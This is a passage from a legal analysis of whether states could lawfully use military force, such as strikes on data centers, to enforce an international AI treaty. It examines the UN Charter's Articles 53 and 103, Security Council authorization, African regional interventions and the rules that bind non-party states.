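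Article 26 lists who may start the process: the heads of state together, the nine-member council, a member state that requests it, the organization's executive secretary, the OAU or the UN. A request from the affected government is therefore only one of several routes. Article 26 doesn't mention approval by the UN Security Council, so Hathaway and colleagues overstate it when they cite it as explicit permission to act with or without that approval. Article 52 requires ECOWAS to inform the UN of any military intervention but doesn't require it to wait for an answer.

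The final ground in Article 25 is the hardest to defend as consent because a government that joins can't know what it has agreed to. The strike clause in MIRI's Agreement has the same problem because it can be rewritten.

### Whether consent takes force outside Article 53

Article 53 allows the Security Council to use regional bodies for enforcement, but those bodies may take "no enforcement action" without its authorization. *Reading Article 53 Against the Practice It No Longer Describes* (Rawat and Sinha, 2026) traces this rule to the years between the world wars, when regional security pacts answered to no central body and failed to prevent the second war. The Charter's drafters wanted a wider group of states to judge the case before a regional majority used force.

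The Charter doesn't define "enforcement action". The International Court of Justice considered the term in *Certain Expenses*, a 1962 advisory opinion on whether UN members had to help pay for peacekeeping. The court treated enforcement as coercive, and held that the UN force in Egypt was not enforcement because the states concerned had consented to it. According to Rawat and Sinha, most scholars apply the same distinction to Article 53 and don't count a regional deployment as enforcement action if the host state accepts it.

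Peter Harrell extends the distinction to consent given by treaty, and Hathaway and colleagues adopt his argument. Harrell reasons that Article 53 concerns only force that would breach Article 2(4) without Security Council authorization. He regards force within a treaty's terms as consented to, so he concludes that the regional body does not need the Council's authorization to use it.

The argument is valid if the target state still consents. *Certain Expenses* is weak support for relying on consent that a government gave years earlier and now rejects, because Egypt agreed to a particular UN force when the UN was about to send it. If the government objects when the operation begins, the operation is coercive in the ordinary sense.

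Harrell's reading would also make Article 53 largely irrelevant to force used within a regional organization. Every member has accepted the organization's founding treaty. If that acceptance counted as consent to any force the treaty allows, a broad enough clause would let a regional majority use force against a member without the Security Council's authorization. Harrell's supporters can reply that Article 53 would still cover attacks on outsiders and force that goes beyond the treaty's terms. That is correct, but the Charter's drafters would have had little reason to worry about regional majorities if a signature could remove the Council's control over what those majorities did to their own members.

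The AU's own statements favor the stricter view. In a 2005 plan for its standby force, the AU undertook to "seek UN Security Council authorisation of its enforcement actions". Svicevic points out that the plan is not binding, that seeking authorization is different from needing it, and that two later versions omit the sentence. A 2012 conference of experts in Pretoria concluded that the Council must authorize intervention under Article 4(h).

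An adviser can avoid most of this dispute by asking whether the target government currently consents to the operation. If it does, Article 53 is not an obstacle. If it objects, the safer assumption is that a regional body needs the Council's authorization. Even scholars who accept advance consent generally think a binding Council decision overrides it under Article 103.

### Silence and approval after the fact

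States have sometimes argued that the Council can authorize regional force without voting for it, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy ordered the navy to stop ships from delivering more weapons. He called the operation a quarantine because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. Instead of relying on Article 51, his government cited a recommendation from the Organization of American States (OAS) that its members take measures, including armed force, to keep the weapons out.

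Leonard Meeker, the State Department's deputy legal adviser, defended the quarantine by arguing that the OAS had only recommended force, so no member had to use it, and that a voluntary measure was not "enforcement action". This argument reads too much into *Certain Expenses*, because sailors who board a foreign ship at gunpoint are using coercion whether or not their government had a duty to send them. Meeker also argued that the Council could authorize an operation implicitly and after it had begun. The Council had debated the quarantine and had not acted on a Soviet draft resolution condemning it.

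The veto weakens the second ground. The United States could have blocked any resolution against the quarantine, so the absence of one shows very little about what the Council thought. If silence were enough, every regional operation supported by one permanent member would be lawful. An AI coalition led by the United States and China could use either country's veto to keep the Council silent.

Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (2022) proposes a narrower version for Africa, in which the Council would be presumed to endorse any intervention that the AU Assembly had approved under Article 4(h), unless the Council decided otherwise. The essay compares this to how practice changed the effect of Council abstentions, but it doesn't claim that the law has already changed. It also accepts that, because the ban on force is peremptory, states would have to recognize the new rule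 as peremptory too. It suggests they might, since the rule would serve the peremptory ban on atrocities. An AI coalition could not use that reasoning, because no peremptory norm forbids training a large model.

West Africa provides the main examples of approval after the fact. In 1990, Liberia's president, Samuel Doe, asked ECOWAS for help against rebels who had taken most of the country. ECOWAS troops landed that August without the Security Council's authorization. In November 1992, the Council commended ECOWAS for its efforts in Resolution 788.

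In Sierra Leone, Nigerian troops were already fighting the 1997 coup leaders at President Kabbah's request when the Council adopted Resolution 1132 that October. The Council supported ECOWAS's efforts to end the crisis, imposed an oil and arms embargo, and authorized ECOWAS to stop and inspect ships to enforce it. In February 1998, ECOWAS troops drove out the junta without the Council's authorization, but the Council welcomed the end of the junta's rule.

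These cases show that the Council may tolerate or even praise regional force that it never approved, but they are weaker evidence that praise makes such force lawful. When the Council wanted ECOWAS to use force against ships, it gave explicit permission. Both operations had an invitation from a president, though Doe controlled little of his country by then, so the Council could commend ECOWAS without accepting that a regional body may intervene against a government's wishes.

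The AU's 2005 Ezulwini Consensus accepted that the Security Council should approve regional interventions, but held that in urgent cases approval could come "after the fact". An AI coalition might want to strike a data center on this basis, because a training run could finish before the Council agreed on a text. But a permanent member could then veto approval, and the coalition would have carried out an unauthorized strike that it could not reverse.

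### What African organizations have done in practice

Article 4(h) came closest to being tested in Burundi. President Pierre Nkurunziza's decision to seek a third term in 2015 led to protests, a failed coup and killings. In December the AU's fifteen-member Peace and Security Council authorized a force of up to 5,000 and gave Burundi 96 hours to accept it. The council said that if Burundi refused, it would recommend that the Assembly act under Article 4(h). Nkurunziza refused and threatened to fight the troops. At the end of January 2016 the Assembly declined to send them without Burundi's consent and sent a delegation of presidents instead.

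The Assembly would not use Article 4(h), and Burundi did not invite a deployment. Svicevic infers that the AU may be unwilling to treat Article 4(h) as sufficient consent, since it asked Burundi to agree and also appealed to the UN Security Council. The inference is reasonable but limited, because Burundi's army would have resisted and some presidents probably disliked the precedent for reasons unrelated to Article 53. A coalition enforcing an AI treaty would face the same reluctance, and the government it threatened might have a much stronger army.

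In The Gambia, President Yahya Jammeh lost the December 2016 election to Adama Barrow, accepted the result and then changed his mind. Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal on January 19, 2017, and appealed for help from ECOWAS, the AU and the UN. The Security Council adopted Resolution 2337 the same day. The resolution endorsed the decision by ECOWAS and the AU to recognize Barrow as president, and supported ECOWAS's effort to uphold the election result "by political means first". Some members, including Bolivia and Uruguay, said that the resolution did not authorize force. ECOWAS troops crossed the border that evening, and Jammeh left the country two days later.

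The main legal basis for the intervention was Barrow's invitation, although he did not control the country when he gave it. The Security Council's recognition of him as president made up for much of that weakness. Corten (2023), in *Intervention by Invitation*, sees this as part of a newer practice in which the Council helps settle who may invite an intervention, without necessarily authorizing it. If two rivals claimed to govern a state with an illegal data center, a similar resolution would help the coalition more than anything in its own treaty.

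In **Niger**, ECOWAS relied more heavily on its clause. The presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, on July 26, 2023. Four days later, ECOWAS gave the coup leaders a week to restore him and warned that it might use force. It activated its standby force in August. Bazoum had published an appeal for international help in restoring constitutional order, but he had not expressly asked for troops, so the legal case for intervention depended mainly on the protocol's provision on coups.

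ECOWAS never sent the force, so nobody had to decide whether the clause was a sufficient legal basis for it. The threat still needed a legal basis, because the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be. An AI treaty that threatens strikes as a deterrent has to meet that test even if no strike is ever carried out.

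Mali and Burkina Faso, which also had military governments, said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war against them. The three countries then formed a defense pact, and in January 2025 they completed their withdrawal from ECOWAS. Sanctions and older grievances also contributed to the split, but the threat of force under the protocol did not keep the three countries in the organization. A party threatened under an AI treaty could likewise withdraw, keep its AI chips, and find allies.

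Benin was a much easier case for ECOWAS. On December 7, 2025, soldiers announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon, but they had not captured him. Obasi reports in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* that Talon's government asked for help and that Nigeria's air force then struck positions linked to the plotters. Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Sierra Leone supplied ground troops through the ECOWAS standby force, and the coup failed within hours.

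ECOWAS named the 1999 protocol as its legal basis, according to Atlantic Post's *ECOWAS orders standby force to Benin after failed coup attempt*. The protocol did cover an attempted coup, and it gave ECOWAS a procedure and a force to send, but Talon's invitation would have been a sufficient legal basis without it. Amani Africa's *Guinea-Bissau, not Benin, the real test of the efficacy of ECOWAS’s response* reports that French forces coordinated with the operation and provided logistical support. The protocol could not authorize this because France is not a member of ECOWAS, but Talon's invitation could.

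Rawat and Sinha argue that African practice is nevertheless changing Article 53. Governments that criticize ECOWAS in the Security Council object to interference or sanctions, but almost never to its failure to get authorization. In December 2023 the Council agreed, in Resolution 2719, that UN members' dues could cover up to 75 percent of the cost of AU-led operations it authorizes. In their view, the Council's real decision is increasingly whether to pay for a force that others have already decided to send. But the UN has not yet funded an operation this way, and an attempt to do so in Somalia failed in May 2025 after the United States objected.

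States did stay silent, as Rawat and Sinha say, but most of the recent operations had the host government's agreement. States therefore had little reason to object under Article 53, and their silence can't show that they accept enforcement without such agreement. Rawat and Sinha also acknowledge that practice has limits. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that states have not generally recognized a power to modify a treaty through later practice.

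### Whether an AI treaty body would be a regional arrangement

The Charter doesn't define a "regional arrangement". At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Egypt proposed a definition that required members to be neighbors with shared interests or cultural ties. The other delegates rejected it because it might exclude too much. Article 52 requires only that the arrangement deal with matters of peace and security "appropriate for regional action" and be consistent with the UN's purposes.

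A treaty led by the United States and China and open to every state would fit poorly under the term "regional arrangements" in Article 53. Its members would share no region, and its supporters regard superintelligence as a danger to everyone, wherever a company builds it. Chapter VIII of the Charter, which contains Articles 52 and 53, also contrasts regional bodies with a universal one, and a treaty meant to include the whole world belongs with the universal one. That contrast counts against an argument supporters could make, that the term covers any limited group of states with a common security interest.

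If the treaty body is not regional, Article 53 doesn't apply to it, but the coalition still needs one of the usual grounds for using force, because Article 53 restricts a power that must come from somewhere else. NATO's members have long described their alliance as one of collective self-defense under Article 51 rather than a regional arrangement. That description lets them respond to an armed attack without first asking the Council, but it gives them no right to attack a state that has not attacked anyone.

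The coalition would also be unable to use the arguments that depend on Article 53. Meeker's claim about silence and the Ezulwini position on later approval both concern what counts as Security Council authorization for a regional body. A worldwide AI agency would have to persuade states to apply those disputed ideas to a new kind of organization.

Neighboring countries could still make a regional AI treaty, perhaps among European states that share power grids and data networks. Article 53 would then apply to any strike on a member that objected, and Article 54 would require the treaty's members to keep the Security Council fully informed of what they had done and what they were planning. A government that had to announce a planned strike to the Council might lose surprise, but the target could state whether it consented.

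## Article 103 and authorization by the Security Council

When two treaties on the same subject conflict, the later one normally governs relations between states that have joined both. But under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter duties prevail over conflicting duties under "any other international agreement". An AI treaty therefore can't override the Charter's ban on force just by coming later.

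Koplow (2016), in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat*, asks whether states could avoid Article 103 by writing that their treaty applies "notwithstanding" the Charter. Koplow leaves the question open and prefers to argue that the treaty does not conflict with the Charter. That argument is safer, because if one word were enough, states could avoid Article 103 in any treaty by including it.

### When a treaty duty gives way

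Article 103 determines which of two conflicting duties a state must perform. Lawyers disagree about what happens to the treaty that imposes the other duty. In 2006 a study group of the International Law Commission concluded that the conflicting rule becomes inapplicable only to the extent of the conflict, while some scholars think the rule is void. Kolb (2004) takes a middle position in *Does Article 103 of the Charter of the United Nations Apply*, arguing that a treaty duty is void if it can't be reconciled with one of the Charter's own substantive rules, usually because that rule is peremptory. In Kolb's view, if a Security Council decision temporarily prevents states from carrying out an otherwise acceptable treaty, the treaty resumes when the decision ends.

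Kolb's example of a temporary conflict is the dispute that followed the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand over two suspects. Libya relied on the Montreal Convention, a treaty on aviation sabotage that let it try the men itself. In March 1992 the Council required Libya to comply. The International Court of Justice refused to protect Libya's claimed treaty rights while the case continued, because Article 103 appeared to give the Council's decision priority. The Montreal Convention remained in force throughout.

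Whether an AI treaty's compute caps survive could depend on whether a single duty yields to the UN Charter or the whole treaty is void. Suppose State A plans to bomb a data center in State D, a non-party, and asks State C, a party, to let A's bombers through, citing the duty in Article I of MIRI's draft not to impede such measures. If helping would put C in breach of the Charter, Article 103 lets C refuse without violating the AI treaty, but C must still enforce the caps and admit inspectors. If the whole treaty is void because it conflicts with a peremptory norm, C could let its largest AI company exceed the training cap without breaching any treaty duty.

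### Whether a permission can conflict with the Charter

Article XII of MIRI's draft provides that a party "may" undertake Protective Actions, so it doesn't require any party to use force. A party can obey both the AI treaty and the UN Charter by not using force. Since Article 103 of the Charter refers only to conflicting obligations, a party's lawyers could argue that it doesn't apply to a permission.

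That argument would not help A. If there is no conflict, Article 2(4) still binds A, and A has no defense for bombing D. Some lawyers define conflict more broadly, so that a permission can conflict with a prohibition. On that definition the prohibition prevails, and A is again in breach. A drafter therefore can't make a strike lawful by writing "may" instead of "shall". There is little authority on which definition is right, partly because courts and scholars have mostly discussed conflicts with binding Council decisions. *Article 103 of the United Nations Charter* notes this focus.

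The parties' promise not to answer a Protective Action with sanctions is different because it is a duty. If the Council ordered all UN members to impose sanctions on A for bombing D, C could not both obey the Council and keep its promise to A. Article 103 would require C to impose the sanctions. But if A were the United States or China, it could veto the resolution.

Koplow's argument that there is no conflict relies on the same disputed theory of advance consent that Hathaway and colleagues defend, so A cannot use it to justify a strike on D.

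### How the Council can authorize force against any state

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can act against a state whether or not that state joined the AI treaty. The Council must first determine under Article 39 that a state has committed aggression, or that there is a breach of the peace or at least a threat to it. It can then order sanctions under Article 41, or use force under Article 42 if it considers that sanctions have failed or would be inadequate. Under Article 25, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions.

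The Charter's drafters expected members to make troops available to the Council, but states never made the necessary agreements. The Council instead asks or authorizes willing states to act. In June 1950 it recommended that members help South Korea repel the North's invasion, and in November 1990 it authorized "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

Suppose the Council authorized force against a data center in D. D accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN, so it would not matter that D had rejected the AI treaty and attacked nobody. D also could not claim self-defense against states that stayed within the authorization.

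An authorization could be useful even if the host government consents. According to *Intervention by Invitation*, the Council tended to authorize interventions in the 1990s even when the official authorities had agreed to them, as in Haiti in 1994. An authorization would spare the coalition a dispute over who may consent on D's behalf.

It is less clear whether an authorization overrides A's other treaties, such as a non-aggression pact with D. An authorization lets A act but doesn't oblige it to, and Article 103 gives priority only to "obligations". Rudolf Bernhardt and several other scholars therefore limit the article to binding decisions. Kolb and others extend it to authorizations, because otherwise a state's old treaties could prevent it from joining an operation the Council wanted. Kolb adds that states have recently set such treaties aside without controversy. His reading fits better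 with how the Council now works. The Council could avoid the dispute by stating that its authorization applies despite any other agreement, as it did in similar language in its 1990 sanctions on Iraq.

### Whether AI development could be a threat to the peace

The Charter doesn't define "threat to the peace", and the Council has wide discretion to decide what counts as one. A threat need not be an armed attack or even unlawful. In 2014, for example, the Council described the Ebola epidemic in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security.

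The Security Council's treatment of weapons proliferation is the closest precedent for AI. In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, the Council found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to peace. It required every state to adopt laws to keep those weapons from terrorists and other private groups. India, Israel and Pakistan had to comply although they had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Resolution 1718, adopted in 2006, the Council applied similar reasoning to North Korea, calling its nuclear test a "clear threat".

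For AI, the Council could follow Resolution 1540 and require all states to prevent companies from training models above a fixed limit, or follow Resolution 1718 and find that a particular program in D threatened the peace. Both resolutions are precedents for imposing binding rules on non-parties, but not for using force against them. During the debate on Resolution 1540, Britain assured other members that the resolution did not authorize enforcement action against anyone, and the Council limited Resolution 1718 to measures short of force.

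Supporters would also have to explain why training a model is comparable to building a weapon of mass destruction. Treaties had covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for decades before Resolution 1540, whereas many governments regard large AI models as ordinary commercial products. The Council could more easily start with a finding about the use of AI to make biological weapons, since Resolution 1540 already covers those weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at a Council meeting in September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a narrow agreement on that use.

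*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the meeting was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). Russia's representative wanted each country to set its own controls.

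The Council has done little on AI beyond holding debates. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that only four of its fifteen members joined a statement on AI in December 2025. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) attributes the lack of formal agreements to divisions among member states, especially the permanent members. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* calls the implications of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped" and adds that the permanent members lack the consensus needed even to create a dedicated committee on AI.

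These positions would presumably change if the United States and China had negotiated an AI treaty together. But the Council would still need nine votes, and no veto from Russia, Britain or France, to authorize force.

### How arms treaties refer violations to the Council

Existing arms treaties leave the use of force to the Security Council. Under Article XII of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors report violations to the agency's director general, who passes them to its Board of Governors. The board calls on the state to comply and reports the violation to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It may also cut off assistance, demand the return of nuclear material or suspend the state's membership rights, but it cannot authorize an attack.

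This route can be slow. The board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions in December 2006, fifteen months after the finding. A company could finish a large training run in less time.

The IAEA board again found Iran in breach on June 12, 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. The finding might have helped persuade other governments that Iran was hiding something, but it gave Israel no legal right to attack. An AI agency's report that D had exceeded a compute cap would likewise give no state a legal right to attack D.

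Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention works similarly. The parties may suspend a violator's rights or recommend collective measures that comply with international law. They must bring cases of "particular gravity" to the attention of the General Assembly and the Security Council. Syria joined the convention in 2013, but its forces continued to use chemical weapons. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over those attacks. In 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons facilities without the Council's authorization. Britain defended the strikes as humanitarian intervention and did not cite the convention as authority.

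An AI treaty could improve on these clauses by setting deadlines, for example by requiring inspectors to send their evidence to the Security Council within 48 hours of finding a run above the cap. A referral gives the Council better evidence, but any permanent member can still veto a response.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to solve this problem for nuclear weapons in 1946. A report directed by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, proposed an international authority with exclusive control over dangerous atomic activities. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal to the UN, and Baruch added a demand that violators be certain to face punishment.

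Baruch told the UN on June 14 that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Koplow quotes his reason: "The bomb does not wait upon debate." MIRI makes much the same argument about superintelligence, but Baruch's solution was legally different. He wanted the permanent members to give up the veto in this one field so that the Security Council could act by vote, rather than letting each country decide for itself when to attack.

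The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and it refused to give up its veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was working. Moscow also had reason to expect to lose most votes in a Council where American allies held the majority. Acheson thought the demand for punishment added nothing useful and would almost certainly prevent Soviet agreement. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the main proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the commission's work.

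The Baruch Plan never became a treaty text, so it is weak evidence of what the law allows. But it shows why a country that expects to be outvoted will insist on a veto, such as the one MIRI's Agreement gives the United States and China.

### Ways around the veto

The permanent members could promise in an AI treaty not to veto action against serious violations. Such a promise would probably be lawful, because the Charter allows but doesn't require them to veto resolutions. A promise to abstain is legally safer than a promise to vote yes, since Article 39 requires the Council to make its own judgment about the threat.

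A promise in the AI treaty not to veto resolutions authorizing force would not change the Council's voting rules. If the United States vetoed a resolution despite its promise, the resolution would still fail, though other parties could complain that it had violated the treaty. If only the United States and China made the promise, Russia, Britain and France could still use their vetoes. If all five made the promise and kept it, nine votes would be enough to authorize force against a party or a non-party.

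According to Koplow, 104 countries supported a code of conduct in 2015 to limit the use of the Security Council veto in cases of mass killing, but the United States, China and Russia resisted. An AI treaty that relied on a similar promise would need the United States and China, its two likely leaders, to accept a limit on their vetoes in disputes over data centers.

Koplow prefers a new body outside the Security Council, intended for a future treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. Parties to that treaty could not safely disarm if a single veto could protect a violator. All five permanent members would belong to the body, but none could block its decisions. It would probably decide by a supermajority, either of all parties or of a smaller executive council, and would act only when a veto had stopped the Security Council from acting. By contrast, MIRI's Agreement allows vetoes in its Executive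 Council but requires no vote before a strike.

Koplow concludes that such a body could lawfully authorize force, but calls this "a close case". The body's power would depend on consent that each party gave on joining and could not later withdraw. If a functioning government can withdraw its consent, the body could not authorize a strike over that government's objection. Even on Koplow's view, the body could use its powers only against states that had joined, which would leave the others to the Security Council. Koplow also accepts that other countries could not realistically invade the United States, Russia or China, whatever the treaty allowed. An AI treaty led by the United States and China would have the same weakness, because the companies most able to exceed its caps are in those two countries.

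The parties could also ask the **General Assembly** for support. Under its 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, the Assembly may recommend collective measures when a veto prevents the Council from acting. Those measures may include armed force, but only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Training a dangerous model would at most be a threat to the peace, so a recommendation to bomb D would exceed the resolution's terms. It also wouldn't release A from Article 2(4), because such a recommendation isn't binding.

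The Assembly could do more to support an embargo. In May 1951 it recommended that states stop sending arms, oil and other strategic goods to China and North Korea during the Korean War. It could recommend, by a two-thirds majority, that states stop selling AI chips to D. Most exporters could probably refuse to sell even without a recommendation, subject to their trade treaties.

Finally, states could amend the Charter. Koplow mentions a rule under which it would take two permanent members, instead of one, to block a resolution. All five permanent members would have to ratify that change. Even then, the United States and China could still protect each other by voting together.

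### Implied and revived authorization

A coalition that can't get a new resolution may argue that the Council has already authorized force. The United States and Britain made this argument about Iraq in 1998 and 2003.

In both years they argued that Iraq's breaches of the 1991 ceasefire had revived the Council's 1990 authorization to use force, which covered restoring peace in the area as well as freeing Kuwait. In November 1998, a month before Operation Desert Fox, the Council condemned Iraq's refusal to work with inspectors as a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms, but did not mention force.

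The American and British case looked stronger in 2003. In November 2002 the Council had unanimously decided in Resolution 1441 that Iraq was in "material breach", given it a final opportunity to disarm and warned of "serious consequences". But when the Council adopted the resolution, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, said that it contained no "hidden triggers" for war. Under its terms, the Council was to meet again to consider any further breach. Early in 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain sought another resolution but gave up when they could not get enough support.

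Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, advised on March 7 that a further resolution would be the safest legal course, but that there was a reasonable case for relying on revival. Ten days later he stated publicly that the authority to use force had revived. The invasion began on March 20. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior lawyer at the Foreign Office, resigned because she considered the invasion unlawful.

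The main objection is that the Council had set the terms of the ceasefire, so only the Council could decide that a breach justified a return to war. Supporters answer that Iraq had accepted a conditional ceasefire and broken the condition. Even if so, this doesn't explain why Resolution 1441 provided for another Council meeting, or how permission to free Kuwait could extend to overthrowing Iraq's government twelve years later. Most international lawyers rejected the supporters' argument, and in 2010 a Dutch government inquiry found no adequate legal mandate for the invasion.

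Governments learned from this dispute, and when the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006, it specified that it was acting under Article 41. That made it much harder to claim that the resolutions implied permission for force. If the Council called D's AI program a threat to peace and warned of serious consequences, A should not treat that warning as permission to strike.

An authorization for strikes on data centers should expressly mention force, identify the facilities and expire on a fixed date. The Council's 1990 authorization of force against Iraq had no expiry date, so the United States or Britain could have vetoed any resolution to end it.

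## States that never joined the treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that if only the United States and China stopped advancing AI, the next most advanced country would probably overtake them within a couple of years. MIRI therefore wants the agreement's limits to apply everywhere, including in states that never joined. Without authorization from the Security Council, a coalition would need another source of authority over those states, and it would look first to the treaty.

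### How an outsider takes on a duty

Articles 34 to 38 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention set out the *pacta tertiis* rule. Article 34 requires an outside state's consent before a treaty can bind it. Article 35 makes consent to a duty hard to infer, because the parties must intend the provision to create the duty and the outside state must expressly accept it in writing. If State D never joined an AI treaty but happened to stay below the training cap for five years, it would still have no duty under the treaty.

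The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) explains that a non-party's acceptance amounts to a second agreement alongside the treaty. The Commission's members all agreed that a treaty alone could not impose duties on a non-party, but they disagreed about whether it could give a non-party rights before that state accepted them.

A customs dispute between Switzerland and France shows how closely courts read a non-party's acceptance of a treaty. After the Napoleonic Wars, treaties created free zones near Geneva by keeping French and Sardinian customs posts back from the border, so that the city could trade freely with nearby farms. Article 435 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles declared these arrangements out of date. Switzerland, which was not a party to that treaty, told France in a note that it could "acquiesce" in Article 435 but not in abolishing the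 zones. France moved its customs posts to the border anyway. In *Free Zones of Upper Savoy and the District of Gex* (1932), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Article 435 bound Switzerland only as far as the Swiss note had accepted it, and that France had to pull its customs line back.

D could copy the Swiss approach by writing to the coalition that it accepts the training cap but rejects the strike clause. It would then owe the parties a duty to respect the cap, and under Article 37 it could not drop that duty without their consent unless D and the parties had agreed otherwise. If D exceeded the cap, injured parties could take countermeasures, but they could not bomb it.

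A treaty can give non-parties rights more easily than it can impose obligations on them. Under Article 36, a non-party is presumed to assent to a right unless it indicates otherwise, though it must meet any conditions attached to the right if it uses it. An AI treaty could offer non-parties computing time in monitored facilities on condition that they disclose what they run. If D used the service and hid its work, the coalition could stop providing it. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can also bind non-parties by becoming customary law, but this takes much longer.

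Even if Article XII is read as merely giving A permission to act, it would impose a duty on D, because the permission is useless unless D has to tolerate the strike. Max Huber, the arbitrator in a 1928 dispute over the island of Palmas, rejected a similar attempt to use a treaty against an outsider. The United States claimed that it had acquired the island from Spain under their 1898 peace treaty, while the Netherlands claimed the island as its own. Huber held that no treaty could be interpreted "as disposing of the rights of independent third Powers". Likewise, A and C cannot give away D's right not to be attacked.

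Article 30 of the Vienna Convention leads to the same result. When one state has joined two treaties on a subject and another has joined only one of them, the treaty they share governs their relations. A and D are both parties to the UN Charter, so the Charter governs relations between them.

Some of MIRI's wording does not reflect this limit. In the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, "the nation in which the site is present" must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and foreign officials may meanwhile inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. Other sentences in that article suggest that the drafters meant only parties. If they meant non-parties too, D could still refuse to admit inspectors, and foreign officials who stopped cars on its roads would violate its sovereignty.

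*Article I* also provides that only parties may own or operate certain AI chips. This provision has no effect as a rule for D, but it is mostly unobjectionable as a promise among the parties not to supply D. A note to the article cites India, Pakistan and Israel, which acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the note, a non-signatory's superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. That danger may be a good reason to want universal membership, but it does not make a treaty binding on states that haven't joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members have repeatedly urged those three countries to join, which would make little sense if the treaty already bound them.

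### Treaties said to bind everyone

Some lawyers think that a few treaties create *objective regimes*, which every state must respect whether or not it signed. Members of the International Law Commission who supported the idea pointed to demilitarized territories, international waterways and Antarctica. Others thought that custom, or rights offered to all states, explained these cases well enough. The *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* records that the Commission left the idea out because states seemed unlikely to accept it.

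The Åland Islands, between Sweden and Finland, offer the closest precedent for an AI coalition that wants to bind states outside its treaty. In 1856 Russia agreed with Britain and France not to fortify the islands. Finland acquired them when it became independent of Russia, and neither Finland nor Sweden had signed the agreement. In 1920 a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that Sweden could still insist on compliance, and that any state holding the islands had to comply.

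Finland inherited a duty under a treaty it had never signed, because the restriction was attached to the islands and Russia had accepted it while it owned them. No government of D has ever accepted a compute cap. If a province of a member state broke away with a monitored data center in its territory, the coalition might have an argument based on Åland, though a training limit is less closely tied to a place than a ban on forts. Even for Åland, the ten states that signed a new convention in 1921 agreed to ask the League Council what to do about violators rather than authorizing one another to attack them.

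Canal treaties mainly give rights to non-parties. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany, which was a party, to open the Kiel Canal to ships of every nation at peace with Germany. The 1888 convention on the Suez Canal predates Egypt's independence, but Egypt declared in 1957 that it would respect the convention.

The most useful wording is in Article X of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which requires each party to make "appropriate efforts" to ensure that "no one" acts in Antarctica against the treaty's purposes. "No one" plainly includes outsiders. But the article requires those efforts to be consistent with the UN Charter, so it does not permit force that the Charter forbids. The treaty also applies to a continent where most states recognize no sovereign, whereas D's data center is on D's own territory.

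Supporters of a broad AI treaty could also cite a 1949 opinion of the International Court of Justice. After assassins killed the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem, the court advised that the UN could bring a claim even against a non-member state. It reasoned that fifty states, the vast majority at the time, had the power to create an organization whose legal existence others must accept. An AI agency with similar support might therefore be able to claim compensation if D harmed its staff, but a right to claim compensation would not give it the power to bomb D.

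### The League, the UN and aggressor states

Under Article 17 of the League of Nations Covenant, the League would invite a non-member involved in a dispute to accept the obligations of membership for that dispute. If the non-member refused and went to war against a member, the members could apply the sanctions in Article 16, which began with cutting off trade.

The League did not treat refusal itself as an offense. In 1923 Finland and Soviet Russia, which was not a member, were arguing over the autonomy of Eastern Carelia. The League Council asked the Permanent Court for an opinion, but Russia refused to take part and the court declined to answer, observing that states outside the League were not bound by the Covenant. The Council did invoke Article 17 against Japan in September 1938, after Japan had left the League. But Japan was by then fighting a full-scale war in China, whereas D would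 not be at war merely because a company there trained a large model.

Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members act in accordance with the Charter's principles as far as peace and security require. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen read this as imposing duties on states that had never joined. But when the Security Council imposed sanctions on Rhodesia in 1966, it ordered members to comply and only urged non-members to do so. Switzerland, which did not join the UN until 2002, replied that it could not accept mandatory sanctions, though it voluntarily limited its trade with Rhodesia.

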